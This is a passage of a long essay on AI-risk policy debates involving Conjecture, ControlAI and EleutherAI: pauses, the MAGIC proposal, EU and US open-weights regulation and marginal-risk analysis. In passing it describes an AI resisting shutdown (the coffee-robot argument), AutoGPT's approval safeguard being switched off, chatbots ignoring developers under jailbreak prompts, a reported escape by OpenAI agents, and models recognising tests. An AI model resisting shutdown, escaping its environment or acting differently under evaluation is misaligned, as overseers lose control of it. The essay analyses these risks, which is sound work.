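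It largely has. Alfour and Miotti were too confident about how quickly developers would overcome obstacles. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists visual processing, working memory and memory retrieval among the areas where even GPT-5, from 2025, fell well short of AGI, although developers had worked on all of them for much longer than six months. But the five-year window does not close until February 2028, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes major gains by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Alfour and Miotti found in 2023 that their view reliably surprised people, but it would surprise far fewer now.

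### Nobody can control it

According to *AGI in sight*, developers could not make language models truthful, explain why a large model gave a particular answer, or predict what a new model would be able to do. Users were still discovering abilities in GPT-3 more than two years after its release. Alfour and Miotti did not expect training on human ratings to solve the problem, because it does not deal with a model that deceives its raters. They thought even perfect interpretability would not be enough, since part of the reasoning of a model that acts in the world happens outside its network.

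Leahy had long used the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. By 2023 he thought there was a simpler argument, that nobody would try to switch AI off. Companies' share prices depended on deploying it widely, and hobbyists were running open models on their own machines.

Leahy was most worried about programs like AutoGPT, which runs GPT-4 in a loop. It prompts the model to break a goal into steps, carries out the first step, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. When Leahy asked it for an impressive piece of science, it searched the web for promising fields, chose cancer research and started reading about a class of compounds. He had to approve every action, but users could turn this safeguard off. AutoGPT's example goal was to make as much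 money as possible. Leahy thought AutoGPT was too primitive to be very dangerous, but he expected something like it to end the world.

Greenberg asked whether a clever AI would simply understand what its owner meant. Leahy answered that an AI could understand what people wanted without caring about it. ChatGPT, he said, could describe its developers' wishes quite well and then ignore them when a user found the right prompt. Greenberg also doubted that an AI would pursue one goal without limit, because people have many competing drives, and even an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world to win a race. Leahy replied that the athlete would happily trample an ants' nest for a gold medal.

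The comparison with ants holds only if an AI will care as little about people as people do about ants, which is the point in dispute. Language models learn from human writing and ratings, so they might pick up some human restraint along with human skills. The failures Leahy described show that this restraint was unreliable in 2023, but not that it was missing. He accepted that engineers might one day build an AI that dislikes killing people, but said nobody yet knew how.

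Some of the best later evidence for his view comes from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Axios also reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face the month before. Pachocki had strong commercial reasons to say that things were under control. But he did not say that control had already failed, and OpenAI was still able to pause some of its work in response to the escape.

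### Safety work at the leading companies does not change this

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all employed safety researchers, and Alfour and Miotti had heard many arguments that racing might be good for safety. According to these arguments, stronger AIs could help with safety research, and a careful company ought to build AGI before a careless one or an authoritarian country did. An early accident might alert policymakers to the danger, and an AGI built soon would have less computing power for taking over the world. Alfour and Miotti did not answer these arguments individually. They warned that many more people had an interest in defending the race than in slowing it, which is a reason to be suspicious of the arguments but does not refute them.

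If researchers can test their methods only on models that exist, a halt might leave them studying systems too weak to learn much from. Nora Belrose raised this objection in her case against a pause, and it deserved a proper answer because EleutherAI's founders had used a version of it themselves. Conjecture replied elsewhere that existing models still held a "massive amount" of insight about alignment, which researchers should exhaust before anyone built stronger models.

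In July 2023 Miotti gave a more concrete reason to doubt the companies' precautions in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*. Testers looking for dangerous abilities mostly try many different prompts and see how the model responds. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability by finding it, but finding none may only mean that they tried the wrong prompts, so passing the tests cannot prove that the model is safe. Miotti also thought it was too late to test a finished model, because thieves could steal it even if the company never released it. He wanted tests during training and a government body with the power to end a training run.

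That autumn, Leahy and Alfour attacked responsible scaling policies, under which a company keeps building stronger models but promises to test them and to add protections, or stop, if they reach certain levels of danger. They complained that many safety researchers praised these policies in public while privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop. Leahy and Alfour called this "lying for personal gain" and said it allowed companies to portray a halt as an extreme position.

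Several readers objected. One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more achievable. Another suspected that many researchers did not share Leahy's view, and worried that he would treat real disagreement as dishonesty. A more sympathetic reader recalled a US Senate hearing that May, where a senator quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question.

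Altman's answer is a fair reason to distrust what company executives tell politicians, but it is not evidence of what safety researchers privately believed. Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations, so readers could not check how common the behaviour was. Leahy had also kept quiet for years about his fear of systems like AutoGPT, although he was withholding a technical idea, not a policy opinion.

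### Companies build it by choice

Leahy had no patience with executives who blamed their incentives. "You can just not do it," he told Greenberg. He said that someone who builds AI while seeing a 10 or 20% chance that it will kill everyone is like a drunk driver whose keys other people ought to take away.

He also called the race a commons problem, in which each participant would be better off if all stopped but none can make the others stop. The two descriptions are compatible because a company can always withdraw, but withdrawing does little good if its rivals carry on. That is why Leahy wanted governments to act. OpenAI's partial pause in 2026 shows that a company can slow down when it wants to, and that it may do so only after something has gone wrong.

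Countries face the same problem, and no world government can force them to stop. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that racing is not in a powerful country's own interest. They think that supporters of racing underestimate the dangers, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. If they are right, and governments can be persuaded of it, a treaty should be easier to reach than it looks. A participant in the later debate *Safety researchers should take public stance* thought that a ban might be nice in theory but was not "remotely politically tractable", and that governments would probably implement it badly. Leahy held a similar view in 2022.

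### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture also had a technical plan, which it set out in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. It proposed building AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess" by reproducing the steps of human reasoning in software, without copying a brain neuron by neuron. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works although nobody understands how. Most developers were adding more Magic by training ever larger networks, while Conjecture wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was.

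Leahy explained cognitive emulation with an example. Suppose someone who cannot program asks GPT-4 for a piece of code. She has no way to tell whether the code does what she wants or something harmful. If she asks for an explanation, GPT-4 will produce a plausible one, and perhaps a different one if she asks again, because it has no access to the process that produced the code. A cognitive emulation would give her the code along with a record of the reasoning that actually led to it. She could pick any decision in the record, see what evidence it rested on, and check that evidence in turn.

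Leahy thought this was possible because people already build complicated things this way. He did not know exactly how his computer worked, but the thousands of engineers who made it had to explain its parts to one another, so an unbroken chain of explanation existed. Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain. Leahy agreed, and expected neural networks to supply the hunches. But scientists still have to put their results into words before anyone can check them or build on them, and he thought most of science happened at that stage.

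Such a system would be bounded rather than aligned. It would do what a careful user asked and would not invent anything that the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented. Leahy compared it to having a thousand minds of human ability instead of one mind a thousand times cleverer. But earlier in the interview he had said that a thousand ruthless von Neumanns could probably destroy the world. Cognitive emulations would have no goals of their own, which removes one danger, but a ruthless user could give them goals. Conjecture admitted that its plan did not solve the problem of misuse.

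Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* mostly wanted to know how the plan would work. Conjecture withheld the technical details because other companies were racing, and one reader said the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Others noted that researchers had tried to build AI from understandable parts for decades before deep learning overtook them, and that a rival's system would probably become dangerous first. Some readers liked the plan because it was so different from everyone else's. On its website, Conjecture described a more modest plan to train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly as components, and automate ordinary work before moving on to harder problems.

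One reader asked whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning Conjecture's competitors, and in effect it did. Conjecture acknowledged that its path to AGI was slower, so it would lose a race against companies that simply trained bigger networks. Leahy also expected that removing the safety limits from such a system would often make it more powerful, which would tempt anyone in a hurry. Conjecture described its strategy in *An introduction to Alignment* as buying time first while also working on a more limited part of the problem.

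### From a pause to a single laboratory

The first public demand Leahy supported was fairly mild. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leahy and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI were among the signatories. Both men gave up little by signing, since neither Conjecture nor Stability AI was about to train a model stronger than GPT-4.

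Miotti's July proposals were for the British government, which had just set up a £100 million taskforce on AI safety. He wanted two limits based on the computation used in training. Developers above the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would have to accept monitoring, reporting and regular audits. The government would prohibit training above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, unless developers could later show how they would predict and control the results. Companies would also register large training runs in advance and answer questions about how likely they thought their work was to cause human extinction. The taskforce would publish their answers. If a company refused to answer, the taskforce would leave a blank or give its own best guess. He hoped governments would eventually move research on powerful, autonomous AI out of private companies and into a secure international facility,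 a "CERN for AI".

In October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed that idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) on their territory, and would verify one another's compliance. They might also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would be unaffected.

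MAGIC's scientists would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger models, stopping if they could not prove those safe. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work on computers cut off from the internet, and risk prison for revealing secrets. Members would share the benefits, perhaps starting with medical discoveries.

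Hausenloy and colleagues pointed to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They also pointed to unleaded petrol, which was less competitive than leaded petrol until governments intervened. In both cases a safer substitute existed. For AI, they named cognitive emulation as one candidate but conceded there was little evidence yet for any safer design. They also cited the Manhattan Project, which involved 130,000 people, as proof that large secrets can be kept. This is a poor example because Soviet spies passed the project's bomb designs to Moscow.

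They did not address whether any of this was politically feasible. They acknowledged that a single laboratory might slow safety research down, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A more basic difficulty is that if nobody knows how to control AGI, a treaty would not give MAGIC's scientists that knowledge. With no competitors, the scientists could at least stop without falling behind, but they would still have to recognise when to stop, and Miotti had argued in July that tests could not reliably show this.

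MAGIC would also hold enormous power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists as one requirement that no single country end up controlling superintelligence, to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted broad membership for similar reasons, but accepted that security might require keeping most members out of the most advanced research. Leahy also worried about concentrated power, and discussed it on the podcast Eye on A.I. in November 2023.

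### The start of ControlAI

ControlAI seems to have become publicly active in the weeks around Britain's AI Safety Summit, which was held that same month. Miotti still listed Conjecture as his affiliation on the MAGIC paper in mid-October, and Leahy's role at ControlAI began in November, according to Longterm Wiki. One reader of Leahy and Alfour's attack on scaling policies already described a "Connor/ctrl.ai/Conjecture side" of the safety community.

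In *AGI in sight*, Alfour and Miotti had told readers to treat them as biased, because they worked for a company that people could see as a competitor of the laboratories they criticised. ControlAI, a separate group, had the advantage that it sold no AI products. From 2024 it took the case for prohibition to lawmakers and the public.

### What they said about open weights

None of the three men called for a ban on all open models in these texts. Leahy had told the Open Source Initiative that the optimists had the stronger case about the language models of 2022, but that someone would eventually build a system too dangerous to release. A year later he was much more worried. He told Greenberg that if even a well-bounded system leaked or was released as open source, "everyone dies", because malicious people would strip out its safety measures. He claimed to have met such people on Twitter, though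 he doubted they were clever enough to build AGI. He also wanted researchers to stop publishing their methods, which goes further than withholding weights.

Alfour and Miotti said much less about open weights. In *AGI in sight* they criticised OpenAI and DeepMind, which kept their best models closed. Miotti's limits apply to training, so a model above the Horizon Threshold would be illegal whether it was open or closed. He proposed no new restrictions on releasing the weights of models below the Frontier Threshold, and left those models to other regulators.

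A rough calculation shows what MAGIC's limit would have meant for open models. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

floating-point operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate computation | Share of MAGIC's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 32% |
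| Llama 2, Meta's open model from July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 84% |
| Hypothetical model with 20 tokens per parameter | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 120% |

Everything EleutherAI had released was therefore far below the limit. Even Llama 2 would have been legal, though Llama 2's successors probably would not have been. Hausenloy and colleagues regarded models below the limit as largely controllable because they "take supervised actions, not autonomous ones". Leahy knew of a counterexample from years before ChatGPT, when a visitor to his Discord server connected an open language model to his own computer's command line and watched it try to install software.

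Hausenloy and colleagues also wanted MAGIC to lower the limit over time, because they expected better training methods to reduce how much computation capable models need. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would drop below GPT-3's training computation within two years and below GPT-NeoX-20B's within five. Regulators could then forbid volunteers from training another model as large as GPT-NeoX-20B, but they could not recall the open models that people had already downloaded. Better software might by then have made those models more dangerous too.

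## EleutherAI's policy case for open models since 2023

In July 2023, EleutherAI urged the European Union not to regulate volunteers as if they were OpenAI or Google, while Miotti was urging the British government to limit the largest training runs. Over the next 13 months, EleutherAI made similar arguments to the US Senate, a federal agency and the California legislature. It supported regulation in principle but objected to laws that treat anyone who publishes a model as the seller of a finished product.

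### The EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act. It included new duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular tasks. On 26 July EleutherAI and five other organisations, including GitHub, Hugging Face and Open Future, responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Open Future (2023) described the paper as input for that autumn's trilogue, in which the Parliament, the member states and the European Commission negotiate a law's final text.

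Two of their five requests were mild. They asked for a definition of "AI component" and supported the Parliament's plan for an AI Office, which they hoped would consult open-source developers. The other three concerned who would have to comply.

| Provision in the Parliament's draft | Change requested | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(5e) exempted non-commercial open-source components, but apparently not foundation models | State clearly that developing open-source components together and posting them publicly triggers no duties | Open-source models escape some duties, unless they pose a systemic risk |
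| Article 2(5d) exempted research, but not testing in real-world conditions | Allow limited real-world testing, so that researchers can offer public demonstrations | Real-world testing is still outside the research exemption |
| Article 28b gave every foundation-model developer the same duties | Set basic duties for all, and stricter ones for commercial models or those above a threshold | Models that pose a systemic risk carry extra duties |

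Article 28b mattered most. It would have required a quality management system, a rule suited to developers with a product in mind and staff who know the law. It would also have required developers to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal existence, so it was unclear who would have been responsible for the files. In a separate post, EleutherAI said it could not report all the energy data the draft required, because it trained its models on other people's chips and cloud companies regarded some of the figures as proprietary.

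EleutherAI's best example was Pythia. It had published 154 snapshots of each of Pythia's 16 models, or 2,464 in all, and counted more than 5,000 with other variations. It read the draft as requiring separate documentation, testing and reports for each one, and said it could not have repeated the project under such a law. If that reading was right, the Parliament's draft would have made one of the most transparent releases in the field one of the most expensive to publish. But one sentence treating all the snapshots from a training run as a single model would have solved this, so the example is a stronger argument for better drafting than for a broad exemption.

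EleutherAI and its co-signatories accepted much of Article 28b, including that every foundation model in service or on the market should have a risk assessment, technical documentation and checks on its training data. The AI Office would set the threshold for the stricter duties and review it as the technology changed.

The final Act is similar. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, developers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some duties but lose every exemption if their model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about 175 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B needed. The duties began to apply in August 2025. In its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*, Hugging Face told developers that most would mainly have to document their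 models and follow existing copyright and privacy rules, and that many already did. EleutherAI therefore got much of what it wanted, although far larger organisations were lobbying over the same articles and may well have had more influence.

### Where Conjecture's proposals differed

Miotti's plan for Britain also had two levels and left small models alone, so he and EleutherAI did not disagree about models like GPT-NeoX-20B. They disagreed about when the law should apply. The joint paper took its principles from European rules on open-source software. Those rules exempt development and non-commercial supply, and they require the company that builds a component into a product to make sure the product is safe. Miotti wanted officials to monitor the training itself.

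The software principle suits a medical device that gives bad advice, because the manufacturer chose the model, knows what the device is for and can test it on patients' data. The principle works badly for a model that escapes its developer's control, because the harm may come before any manufacturer is involved. EleutherAI's proposed threshold would have covered some of these models, but only once somebody put them into service or on the market.

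The AI Act also allows companies to train and publish models above its limit, which it treats as posing a systemic risk, as long as they take extra precautions. Miotti wanted to prohibit models above MAGIC's limit, which was only a tenth of the Act's, so many models that the EU treats as ordinary would have been illegal.

### The Senate and the open-weights consultation

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, was also looking for ways to hold AI developers to account. NTIA (2023) asked the public which policies would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. Biderman answered much the same question for the US Senate in late 2023, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. She thought audits by developer-approved firms were not enough, and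 that independent researchers needed to be able to inspect models and their training data. She said AI companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits.

She asked for public money so that more people could do this work. She said that EleutherAI, the Canadian institute Mila and LAION held the only major grant for AI research on the government's largest supercomputer. Five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had trained language models with 20 billion parameters or more, but no American university had. She wanted the Department of Energy to spend more on AI research and Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, a program to give researchers computing power.

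She mainly asked for legal clarity about copyright. She said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open about its work but was afraid to be. EleutherAI had its own interest in this because of the books in the Pile, but fear of lawsuits did discourage companies from publishing the training data that outside researchers most needed.

NTIA asked for comments specifically on open weights in February 2024, after President Biden ordered a review of their risks and benefits, and received more than 300 (NTIA, 2024). EleutherAI argued that restricting open weights would have large downsides and comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Open models let the people closest to a particular use decide what a model may do and watch its internals while it runs. A hospital can also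 run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned of extinction, gave NTIA nearly the opposite advice. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI accepted that the models of the day were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, but worried about the precedent of releasing them. Nobody can take back published weights, and there was no reliable way to predict a model's abilities before training or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards. MIRI (2024) therefore wanted developers to release weights only when they could be confident that the release would not cause significant harm.

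EleutherAI and MIRI disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. EleutherAI expected supporters of restrictions to show that the restrictions would do more good than harm, while MIRI expected developers to show that a release was safe. The evidence was thin, and when evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The two groups could therefore have disagreed about the rule even if they had agreed about every model that existed in 2024.

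NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (July 2024) came closer to EleutherAI's position. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This only partly answered MIRI's objection, because monitoring a model after its release cannot undo the release.

### California's SB 1047

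SB 1047 was a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against "critical harms" such as mass casualties. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and everything EleutherAI had built was far below both thresholds. But EleutherAI and the researchers it works with also rely on weights from much richer companies. Those companies might stop publishing weights if they became responsible for what others did with them.

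EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 8 August 2024, in a letter published by Mozilla (2024). They objected to four provisions:

- Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. The three wanted a clearer definition, written with open-source developers, academics and businesses.
- Developers had to name tests that would provide this assurance, even for versions that other people had modified. The three doubted that anyone could do so in good faith and asked Wiener to rethink the duty.
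- A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could decide from 2027 which models the law covered. The three wanted the law to make it update its criteria regularly, in consultation with outsiders.
- The definition of an open-source model left out many models that developers publish with some restrictions on their use. The three asked for a broader one.

They also praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing service. Later that month legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic and others had asked for similar changes, so the letter was at most one of several influences. The bill passed on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base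 the veto on harm to open source.

Two arguments in the letter would not have reassured anyone worried about loss of control. The three wanted regulators to relax the criteria as AI "advances and proves not to cause 'critical harms'", but Leahy had already compared this kind of reasoning to a turkey's trust in the farmer. The three also pointed out that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that a criminal won't use it to write a ransom note. But a kidnapper could write the note by hand, so the comparison holds only if AI also adds little to what a criminal could already do.

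### How to measure marginal risk

By then Biderman and Skowron had helped to write a method for answering that question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea of marginal risk to deliberate misuse. In symbols, if *H* is the harm from one kind of misuse,

marginal risk = E[*H* | release] − E[*H* | baseline],

where E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. The baseline is usually the world as it stands, but it can also be one in which the developer offers the same model only through a paid service. In that case the analyst has to ask how well the service's safeguards work, since users often get round them.

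The method has six steps, adapted from how computer security experts analyse threats. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to find flaws in other software.

| Step | Question | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or governments would search for flaws they could exploit |
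| 2. Existing risk | How serious is this without open models? | Already serious. Attackers need only one flaw, and free search tools have existed for years |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' use of the same tools |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What have open models added? | No known case of successful malicious use |
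| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes. AI can improve their own searches, and they have better access to their systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make this wrong? | Defenders might lack the best tools or fail to use them, or better models might favour attackers |

To illustrate how open and closed models compare, they gave Llama 2 and ChatGPT code from a recently disclosed security flaw. Both identified that the code copied data without checking whether it would fit, so an attacker would have gained little from using the open model. OpenAI would also have struggled to block the request, because a programmer trying to fix the code would ask the same question. This was a single easy example, and the question revealed that there was something to find, but it shows why a closed model is not automatically safer.

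Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached a very different conclusion about sexual images made without the consent of the people shown. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let users with little skill produce them in large numbers and depict a particular person. The models run on an ordinary laptop, and users can easily remove the filters. Because it was too late to stop the models from spreading, they suggested targeting versions made specifically to produce such images and the sites that distribute them.

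This second result makes the method more credible, because it shows that the method does not always favour openness. It is also awkward for EleutherAI, because Kapoor and colleagues traced much of this imagery to offshoots of Stable Diffusion, and EleutherAI had supported the first version of that model. The group therefore had a small part in one of the clearest harms from open weights, judged by a standard that two of its leaders helped to write.

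### What the method leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these six had not shown that open models increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong. In biology, for example, two studies had found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding dangerous information, and information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon. But those two studies tested the models available by early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models improved.

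They wanted researchers to fill the gaps, but researchers have largely not done so. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release can miss later harm, because users may fine-tune away a model's protections. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, showed how better reasoning can make misuse more practical if people can still get round the safeguards.

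Choosing a baseline causes another problem. Suppose each new open model raises the total expected harm from open models by 10%. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after eight releases the expected harm is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times its starting level. A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against a fixed date, but that would unfairly blame new models for things people could already do with old ones. Both comparisons are useful, and a developer who reports only the comparison with earlier models will nearly always look harmless.

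Kapoor and colleagues did not present their method as a rule for deciding what to release. It does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it cannot assess unforeseen dangers.

### Biderman and Skowron on extinction and power

The paper mentions extinction only in a footnote, where Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios". The paper has 25 authors, so the footnote is weak evidence of what any one of them believes. They also noted that their views were not necessarily those of their employers. Skowron's known contributions to this debate are mostly joint texts like this one, so it would be unwise to infer Skowron's personal estimate of the danger from them.

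Biderman told the Senate that AI safety was "a real and pressing issue", and that the filters on popular commercial models did more to make them look safe than to make them safe. In *Lessons from Stella Biderman*, an August 2026 interview, she said that nobody should be developing frontier models if the goal is the safest possible world. But she has other goals, and she fears what AI's owners might do with it as well as what AI itself might do. In the same interview, she said that democracy mattered to her and described exports of technology as a critical part of modern imperialism.

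Kapoor and colleagues gave a concrete version of the second fear. If most people rely on a few closed models, the companies that own them alone decide which outputs to allow, much as social media companies decide what users may post. Anyone can adjust an open model to behave differently. But Kapoor and colleagues did not expect open weights to eliminate the concentration of power. Open weights help people who adapt models more than people who want to train a rival. Training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing, and the market for chips would remain as concentrated as before.

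Biderman's best evidence on who should study AI came from mathematics. In 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model for mathematical problems, and then worked with academics on Baldur, a system for formal proofs built on Minerva. Google released neither, and Biderman told the Senate that the academics who had helped create Baldur lost access when the project ended. EleutherAI built and published its own mathematical models, and researchers at more than a dozen universities contacted it. The Baldur case shows that a company can end a line of research by withdrawing access to a model, though the interest in EleutherAI's models doesn't show that they were safe to release.

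Some of the joint EU paper's best evidence was about training data. A journalist used the public training data behind Stable Diffusion to find images that helped explain why Lensa, a portrait app, had sexualised pictures of women. The model's weights alone would not have been enough to find those images, and many companies that publish weights keep their data private. EleutherAI publishes both, so its case for openness is stronger for its own models than for most of the open models its policies would protect.

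Biderman also told senators that open research had always been the main source of innovation in AI, and that America needed to invest to regain the lead. Conjecture would have read this as an argument for secrecy. EleutherAI's early models may have taught the leading companies very little, but a group that takes credit for open research's contribution to progress also bears some responsibility for how fast AI advances.

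### Whether marginal risk can answer a fear of losing control

Kapoor and colleagues designed their method for misuse, and several of its steps fail when the danger is the AI itself. The first step is to identify the attacker and their resources, but with loss of control there may be no attacker, and the AI's abilities are uncertain. The fourth is to find evidence that open models have already done harm. This is useful for scams, because society survives them and can learn from them, but evidence of a catastrophe that nobody recovers from would come too late. Testing beforehand helps only if the tests are reliable, and according to the 2026 framework, frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

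Even the arithmetic becomes strange. Let *q* be the probability that closed models cause a catastrophe whatever happens to open ones, and *r* the probability that a particular open release causes one if they do not. The release then adds

(1 − *q*) · *r*

to the total risk. If *r* is 5% and *q* is 10%, the release adds 4.5 percentage points. If *q* is 80%, it adds only one. The more dangerous the leading companies are, the less harm the open release appears to do, although everyone is in far more danger. Each of those companies could make the same calculation about its rivals. Leahy's answer was a rule that binds them all, which a method for judging one release at a time cannot recommend.

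EleutherAI's side can reasonably reply that none of this is specific to open weights. If the leading closed models are the most capable, they are the most likely to escape human control, and a law against publishing weights would not stop companies from running them. It would also make it harder for outsiders to check developers' claims about them. Biderman's remedy, making AIs less agentic, would apply to both open and closed models. She might add that researchers are unlikely to learn to control these systems if only a few companies can look inside them.

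Leahy's side can accept most of this and still object to open weights. Nobody can switch off a million downloaded copies, and somebody might connect any one of them to the internet with instructions to make money. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data, which EleutherAI has since tried, makes a model less useful to a terrorist but does not obviously make the model easier to stop. Researchers may need the weights, but that does not mean everyone does. A government laboratory could give independent scientists full access to a powerful model without letting them take a copy.

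The Baldur episode gives Biderman reason to distrust such an arrangement if companies choose the scientists. Her proposal for publicly funded computing comes close to solving this, because a public institution could grant access under rules that no AI company controls. The institution would still have to decide who qualified, and it would probably have turned away EleutherAI's first volunteers, many of whom were hobbyists without the usual credentials.

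## What other founders and alumni think about AI risk

Leahy wants governments to ban superintelligence and Biderman defends open models, but the other people who passed through EleutherAI don't consistently side with either. Leo Gao works at OpenAI but thinks the race to superintelligence is a terrible idea. Curtis Huebner thought catastrophe was likely while he led alignment research at EleutherAI, which publishes its models. Nora Belrose, who heads interpretability there, thinks AI is very unlikely to start plotting against people of its own accord, and that a pause in AI development would make catastrophe more likely.

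A person's estimate of AI risk does not settle whether they support open weights or a halt, so it helps to consider these views separately. It also helps to rely on what people have written or signed, because a change of employer is poor evidence of any of these views.

### Leo Gao at OpenAI

*Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a LessWrong post from 19 September 2025, addressed people who had joined the leading AI companies to make AI safer. According to the post, many of them thought the AI race was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment and would prefer a ban on AGI. The post urged them to say so publicly.

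Gao replied that he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit about this". He said it seemed "really bad" to race to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everyone, and he wished "we could coordinate to not do that". He did not say in that reply whether he wanted a ban on AGI or what form the coordination should take.

The responses to Gao were friendly but mixed. One reader opposed any ban or pause, but thought OpenAI and its rivals needed a culture in which employees felt free to speak about such things. Another was happy to be speeding up AI at OpenAI and thought superintelligence was very unlikely to kill or disempower people in the next few decades. This reader would still support agreeing in advance to ban dangerous superintelligence, which is close to ControlAI's main demand.

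A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts four current OpenAI employees but none of the company's leaders among the signatories. It does not name the four, so it is unclear whether Gao was one of them.

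Gao did sign a milder statement in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), includes him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, along with 329 colleagues and about 800 people from other companies. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for an AI slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask it to begin one.

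People signed for very different reasons. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Gao could have signed for either reason, though his 2025 comment puts him closer to Clyde.

His only known record on open weights is his early work at EleutherAI, and his 2025 comment does not mention them.

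### Huebner, Black and janus

When EleutherAI announced who would run the new institute, it gave both Huebner's name and his screen name, AI_WAIFU. In April 2022 he had replied to a LessWrong post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky did not expect alignment researchers to succeed, and proposed that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity" instead. "Fuck. That. Noise," Huebner wrote. Whatever the odds, he thought aiming for dignity was "tantamount to giving up", and he doubted he would fight nearly as hard for it as for survival.

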